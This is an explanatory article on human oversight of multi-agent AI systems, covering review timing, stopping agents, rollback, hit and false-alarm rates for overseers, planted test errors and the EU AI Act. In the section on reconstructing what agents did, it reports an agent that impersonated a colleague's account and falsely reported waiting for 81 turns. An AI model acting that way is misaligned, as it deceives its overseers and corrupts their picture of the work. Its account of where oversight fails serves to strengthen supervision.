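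Reviewing work later is riskier when other agents build on it in the meantime. Suppose the engineer at the shop won't reach the database worker's change for 30 minutes, and the other workers would need 2 hours to redo their work if she rejected the change. Counting only time, they should carry on if the chance of rejection is below 25%. She can reduce the amount of work they would have to redo by reviewing the database change first, even if the checkout page was ready earlier.

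Final reviews can also fail without the reviewer noticing. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports on a study of 12 people's everyday use of AI, in which users often didn't know that their oversight had lapsed. An engineer can believe she has checked a result when she has only seen that it looks complete.

She can limit the cost of a missed mistake by releasing the software in stages. Suppose the shop makes 40 refunds a day of $20 each and loses $1,980 on each wrong one. If everyone gets the new software at once and the error takes a day to find, the shop loses $79,200. If 5% of customers get it first, the expected loss is $3,960. The full release has to wait a day, but the agents can work on something else. There is a 13% chance that none of the first day's refunds goes to a customer in the 5% group, in which case she learns nothing about refunds from the first stage.

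Auditing a random sample causes no waiting. If the engineer checks 5% of refunds after the shop has paid them, she has a 92% chance of catching at least one of 50 wrong refunds, but a 5% chance of catching an error that happens only once. If wrong refunds keep coming, the first one she catches will on average be the twentieth, by which time the shop has lost $39,600. Sampling can reveal a recurring error that nobody suspected, but it's a poor way to prevent expensive mistakes.

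### Consent and exception with simulated aircraft

Experiments with simulated aircraft conflict on whether a person should approve actions or only object to them. In 2002, Ruff and colleagues had single operators control several remotely operated vehicles during a search for targets. Operators performed clearly better under management by consent, where they approved actions, than under manual control or management by exception, where they could only object. Giving consent may have kept them informed about the vehicles without making them do all the work.

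In another simulation, one person directed unmanned aircraft against a set of targets within a limited time. Management by exception performed best on several measures, but it also led aircraft to destroy more friendly targets by mistake. A company that judged its agents by average speed and accuracy could likewise prefer management by exception and overlook a rise in its worst errors. Operators in the simulation performed worst with a decision aid that predicted when they would be overloaded and suggested what to do about it.

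Some waiting remains even without an approval step. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2014) modelled how many unmanned aircraft one person can control. Some aircraft wait because the operator has lost track of the situation and doesn't realise they need attention. Even with management by exception, these delays cut the predicted number by 36%. A similar loss would reduce the fan-out of 11 in the earlier example to about 7.

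The operator must also be able to take over when something unusual happens. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that oversight matters most in rare events that demand skill and familiarity, and that automation leaves people least prepared for those events. An engineer who hasn't repaired the database by hand for a year will probably be slower at it when the agents fail. The paper suggests that organisations have another person review consequential actions. The review adds a delay, so it suits a change to the live database better than a test run.

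### Stopping all the agents

A stop button works only if the overseer can use it and it stops whatever is causing the harm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists what an overseer needs to intervene: permission, the relevant skill, willingness to act, a correct understanding of the situation, and coordination with anyone who shares the responsibility. The intervention must also be available and address the risk at hand. The engineer may know how to halt the shop's payments but hesitate to do so on a busy Saturday, especially if her boss would blame her for a false alarm.

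In a multi-agent system, stopping the orchestrator may leave other agents running. Suppose the refunds worker has started a subagent and given it a list of 300 refunds to pay, one every 3 seconds. The subagent already has the access it needs, so if the engineer stops only the orchestrator and the refunds worker, the subagent will send another 100 refunds in the next 5 minutes.

A complete stop has to prevent new agents from starting, withdraw existing agents' access, end each running agent and cancel pending actions. The engineer should probably withdraw access first, because her list of agents may be out of date. Once she cancels the key that authorises refunds, no agent can use it, including agents she doesn't know about. This also blocks legitimate refunds until she issues a new key. She should then check that each agent has stopped, since a "stopped" message may refer only to the orchestrator.

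Which agents the engineer can stop also depends on who runs them. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent from shared environments, where no organisation does, and from open environments, which have no central authority. If the shop's agent has passed a payment instruction to a bank's agent, the engineer can stop the shop's agent but has to ask the bank to stop the other one.

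The harm grows from the first wrong action, before she decides to stop the agent. If she takes 20 minutes to notice the refunds, 10 to find out which agent is sending them and 1 to cancel the key, a faster stop button can save at most 1 of the 31 minutes. An alarm on unusual refunds and a record of which agent used the key would save her much more time.

### What rollback can't undo

Rollback returns a system to an earlier saved state. It works well for code in a separate copy, but much less well once several systems have changed. Passi and Singh (2026) warn in *The Oversight Fallacy* that agents act quickly and across many systems, so a small mistake can cascade through later work.

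Undoing only part of such a change can create a new error. If the engineer restores the price column to dollars but leaves the new checkout code in place, the code still expects cents and sells a $20 item for 20 cents. She has to identify every piece of code that depends on the column and restore it all together with the column.

Four of the people who tried Magentic-UI asked for a way to change a completed step and rerun the task from there. Software could offer this for a search or a calculation, but if the agent has already placed an order, rerunning the task may place a second one.

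Some actions cannot be undone by restoring an earlier state. For example, a customer may already have read an email, a stranger may have copied a password, or money may have reached someone else's account. The engineer can send a correction, change the password or ask for the money back, but each is a new action that may fail. If 100 customers each received $1,980 too much and 80 returned it, the shop would still lose $39,600.

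Tests of agents can make recovery look easier than it is. In their review, Zhu and Cai found that researchers often evaluate recovery and verification only in settings they can reset. They recommend giving agents more authority only where evidence supports safe recovery. They also recommend other safeguards, such as limiting what agents can do and detecting failures.

Oversight of an irreversible action has to happen before the action takes effect. If an agent issues refunds, for example, the engineer can require approval for each one, which makes the agent wait, or hold each refund for an hour before the money is sent. The hold lets the agent start its next task immediately, so only the customer waits. It is useful only if a person or an automated check reviews the refunds before the hour ends.

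## Testing whether overseers can still catch errors

Holding each refund for an hour protects the shop only if the engineer reviewing it would notice a wrong amount. Her being at her desk doesn't prove that she would, and neither do 5,000 approvals without an incident. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) divide the case for trusting a system into a claim, evidence, and an argument that connects them. Here the claim is that she would stop a harmful action, and the evidence is her 5,000 approvals. But no argument connects the two, because all 5,000 requests may have been harmless.

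Richard and colleagues warn against assuming human oversight "from the mere presence of an operator". They reviewed 240 testing practices but left open how to show that people can supervise agents, partly because doing so requires experiments with people.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Signal detection theory sorts an overseer's decisions into four groups. Refusing a harmful request is a hit, and approving it is a miss. Refusing a harmless request is a false alarm, and approving it is a correct approval.

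Suppose two overseers each review the same 1,000 requests, of which 40 are harmful:

| | First overseer | Second overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 32 | 4 |
| Misses | 8 | 36 |
| False alarms | 18 | 46 |
| Correct approvals | 942 | 914 |
| Share of requests approved | 95% | 95% |
| Hit rate (share of harmful requests refused) | 80% | 10% |
| False-alarm rate (share of harmless requests refused) | 1.9% | 4.8% |

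Both overseers approve 950 requests, but the first catches eight times as many harmful ones. She also needlessly interrupts the agents less often, so she is better for both safety and speed.

The hit rate alone can mislead too, since an overseer who refuses everything catches every harmful request. The usual measure of how well someone tells the two kinds apart is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

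Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal distribution, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. An overseer who can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones has a d′ of 0. In the table, the first overseer's d′ is about 2.9 and the second's about 0.4. The formula assumes that the apparent riskiness of harmful and harmless requests follows two normal distributions with the same spread, which is only roughly true of commands.

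The hit rate and false-alarm rate together show whether an overseer has become more skilled or just more cautious. Suppose her hit rate rises from 50% to 84% after her boss blames her for a bad refund. If her false-alarm rate has also risen from 16% to 50%, her d′ is still 1. She is no better at telling harmful work from harmless work, and she now stops half of the harmless work.

### Confident reviewers and silent defects

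People's confidence is a poor substitute for these counts. In the main experiment of *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people, mostly intermediate Python programmers, each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks, code that failed the automatic checks in two, and code with a silent defect in the other two, which passed the checks but broke a requirement. Participants were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. They could read and edit the code, run it with their own inputs and question the agent.

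They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they didn't fix the defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence in the first round was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't, so a manager could have learned almost nothing from these ratings about whether a defect had been fixed.

Most participants did try to check the agent's work. The 71 tasks ended as follows:

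| How far the participant got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced a result that exposed the defect, but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In one task, the agent had to write code to total a member's charges, and its version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. The number of tests a reviewer runs is therefore a poor measure of whether any of them could have found the mistake.

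Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of the extra time probably went into the repair, so the gap overstates the effect of looking longer. The researchers also recorded eye movements and heart rate, but neither reliably showed who was catching defects. Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful than their confidence, averaging 4.14 for defects they fixed and 3.49 for those they missed. Because people use such scales differently, these ratings were useful mainly for comparing the same person's work across tasks.

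The 39% is specific to these tasks. The share of people who fixed the defect ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest. The tasks were also short, and at least one participant said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve more effort. The study scored whether people fixed defects but not how often they suspected correct code, so it gives something close to a hit rate but no false-alarm rate.

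### Planting errors in the ordinary queue

A company can test whether its overseers still catch errors by planting known errors in their normal work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* calls these errors canaries and suggests that an overseer who misses one could be given a break, a different task or retraining. If the planted error is a command, the software must stop it from running even if the overseer approves it.

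The planted errors should resemble the ones the company fears. A planted command to delete the whole database would show whether the engineer reads prompts at all. To find out whether she would catch the cents error, the company would have to plant a sensible database change along with refund code that no longer matches it. Wang and colleagues found that the delay between an error entering a multi-agent run and the failure becoming visible was typically about two thirds of the run's length. A realistic test should therefore place many other requests between the database change and the refund code.

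Anthropic's experiment gave each of its 1,053 testers a single dangerous command, which is enough to estimate the hit rate of the whole group but not of one person. If the engineer catches 5 of 10 planted errors, her true hit rate could plausibly be from 24% to 76%. If she catches 25 of 50, the range narrows to about 37% to 63%. Planting 50 errors at one per working day takes ten weeks, but only about 90 seconds of her time each day. To estimate her false-alarm rate, a colleague can review the real requests she refused and count the harmless ones.

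Planting errors more often shows sooner whether an overseer can still catch them, but it also changes her behaviour. After the first three tasks in *Looks Fine to Me*, participants saw how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. One participant suspected a trap and started checking more thoroughly. Practice may also have contributed. People checked about as often in both rounds, but they were better in the second at recognising what their checks had shown.

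The effect of a warning may also fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group had only six people, so the difference is tentative. If the difference is real, a company that tells an engineer about each miss immediately and plants the next error soon afterwards will overestimate how well the engineer catches errors.

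A hit rate also needs a measure of speed beside it, because the engineer can raise hers by reading everything slowly while her agents wait. If her hit rate rises from 50% to 70% but the oldest request in the queue is now two hours old instead of five minutes, she is catching more errors by delaying the work. That delay may be worthwhile for changes to the live database but not for test runs.

Planted errors also have drawbacks as a management tool. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* acknowledges that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may work towards the measure instead of its purpose. For example, an engineer whose bonus depends on catching planted errors will learn to recognise them.

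### The same requests without the queue

A low hit rate doesn't show what is wrong. To find out, the company can have people review a similar set of requests without a queue or a deadline, and compare the results:

| | Hit rate in normal work | Hit rate without hurry | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer A | 40% | 80% | Too many requests or too little time |
| Engineer B | 40% | 40% | Missing knowledge or missing information |

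Engineer A needs fewer requests, while Engineer B needs training or a better display. Giving Engineer B more time would slow the agents without helping her catch more errors. The two sets of requests must be equally difficult, and neither engineer should see the same request twice, because she may remember it.

This comparison should also include review time. If Engineer A spends 20 seconds on a request in normal work and 3 minutes without hurry, her 40-percentage-point improvement takes an extra 160 seconds per request. That adds almost four and a half hours for 100 requests, or about 13 minutes for only the five riskiest.

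Companies can also use unhurried review on real requests by having a second person examine a sample of past approvals. That person is only an approximate standard, since participants in *Looks Fine to Me* missed most of the silent defects even with no queue of other agents. If both reviewers miss the same errors, the comparison will overstate the first reviewer's accuracy.

### Reconstructing what several agents did

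An overseer can judge single requests well and still not know what the agents are doing together. A reconstruction test pauses the job, or waits until it ends, and asks her questions that the logs can answer. In the payment job, they might be:

- Which worker changed the price column, and which workers know about it?
- Has anyone run the refund tests?
- If the database worker stopped now, which other agents would keep going?

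The overseer should answer first from memory and then with her normal tools. If she can answer only with the tools, she depends on having time to look things up. If she can't answer even with them, the display isn't giving her the information she needs.

Good test questions are about facts that an agent's own reports would get wrong. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of some code. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. An overseer who had read only those reports would wrongly say that Alex had received the question.

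The answer key also needs checking. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 failed runs from one public collection, a content filter had shut down the orchestrator and the harness had then produced a final answer that no agent had written. In 21 of those 26 runs, human labellers had blamed a different agent. A company that marked the engineer's answers against such labels would sometimes count a correct answer as wrong.

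A drill can complement a question-based test by measuring how long overseers take to stop an agent. In a copy of the system that handles no real money, someone announces that an agent is sending wrong refunds, then times how long it takes until the last refund goes out. The drill is useful because an engineer can answer nine out of ten questions correctly and still take too long to halt the right agent.

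All of these results eventually go out of date. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent with memory can change from one week to the next without an announced update, and they recommend setting conditions under which test evidence expires. A new model, more agents or a new overseer would be good reasons to repeat the oversight tests.

### Does overseeing agents wear down the skill?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who supervise automated work stop practising the abilities they need to supervise it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. It differs from approval fatigue because a night's rest wouldn't restore a lost skill.

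This position paper reports no new experiment. It draws on decades of automation research, studies in which people who relied on AI thought less critically, early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and developers' accounts of losing concentration. This evidence makes the loss of skill plausible, but most of these studies did not measure how well people caught an agent's errors before and after months of overseeing agents.

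*Looks Fine to Me* supports the argument that oversight depends on skill in the underlying work. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The study found no evidence that heavy use of AI agents erodes this skill, since people with more experience of agents did neither better nor worse. But with 36 people and no measurements over time, it could easily have missed a gradual decline.

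The paper's most speculative idea is a feedback loop. If developers train agents on people's approvals, and tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would make careful review less likely. The paper doesn't measure this effect. A developer could test for it by training one agent on all approvals and another only on approvals confirmed by an independent check, then planting errors in the work of both.

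One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. The paper argues that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions partway through a plan. That makes adapting harder. The improvement between rounds in *Looks Fine to Me* suggests that people can still adapt when they find out what they missed, but in ordinary work they often don't find out.

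### What the remedies cost in speed

The paper recommends several ways to protect overseers' skills, though it doesn't test them. All of them take time.

**Rotation** moves people between tasks, or between doing a task with agents and doing it without them. If overseers change every hour and need 10 minutes to learn what the agents are doing, they spend a sixth of their time on handovers. Longer shifts reduce that share but keep people reviewing the same work for longer. Moving someone from one queue of agents to another may relieve boredom, but it gives them no practice in doing the work themselves.

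**Retained manual work** does give that practice. An engineer who changes code without an agent for half a day every two weeks spends 5% of her working time on it. Nobody knows whether that is enough. To find out using less of her time, a company could time her on a manual database repair every few months and add practice if she gets slower.

**Deliberate friction** makes the overseer think before she can approve a request. She might have to record her own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or state what assumption her approval rests on. In the earlier example of 11 agents sharing one engineer, if the average review took 1.5 minutes instead of 1, the time from request to answer would rise from 3.1 minutes to about 7.2. If only one request in ten needed the extra 30 seconds, it would be about 3.5 minutes. Friction therefore adds little delay when it is limited to a few important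 decisions. If the engineer has to type a reason for every test run, she will probably start pasting the same reason each time.

Users may also dislike the designs that help them most. The paper cites early evidence that people prefer systems that let them rely on AI too much. This preference gives companies that sell agents a reason to leave out the friction.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that it classifies as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as of July 27, 2026.

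Stand-alone systems count as high-risk in certain areas, which the National Law Review says include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, also counts as high-risk. The engineer's coding agents probably fall in neither group, but a team of agents that screened job applicants could fall in the first.

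The requirement doesn't apply yet. It was due to apply to the stand-alone systems from August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed that to December 2, 2027. It will apply to AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028. Systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even without such a change.

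Article 14 doesn't ask for a person to approve every action, and such approval probably wouldn't satisfy it. The article lists what the system must enable overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

| Ability under Article 14 | Contribution of approving every action |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and notice anomalies | Little, if the anomaly lies between two agents' actions |
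| Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the system | None, and many harmless prompts may strengthen the tendency |
| Interpret the output correctly | Only if the prompt shows what the action will do |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | A chance to refuse beforehand, but no way to reverse afterwards |
| Stop the system in a safe state | Blocks the next action, but not one that is already running |

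An introductory passage of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, adds that overseers should have the necessary competence, training and authority. It also calls for mechanisms that help them decide "if, when and how to intervene", and a stream of bare commands does not help them decide this.

It is uncertain how strictly regulators will read the word "effectively". Article 14 sets no minimum hit rate and doesn't mention planted errors. A provider could argue that its system enabled the overseer to refuse a harmful action, even though she didn't refuse it. Test results showing that overseers catch 5% of harmful actions under normal conditions would greatly weaken that argument.

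The article does require human confirmation in one case: when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The EU or a member state can waive this rule by law for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the rule disproportionate. If each person catches 80% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, together they catch 96%. Their mistakes probably aren't independent, so the real figure is likely to be lower. When both check at the same time, the decision waits only for the slower one.
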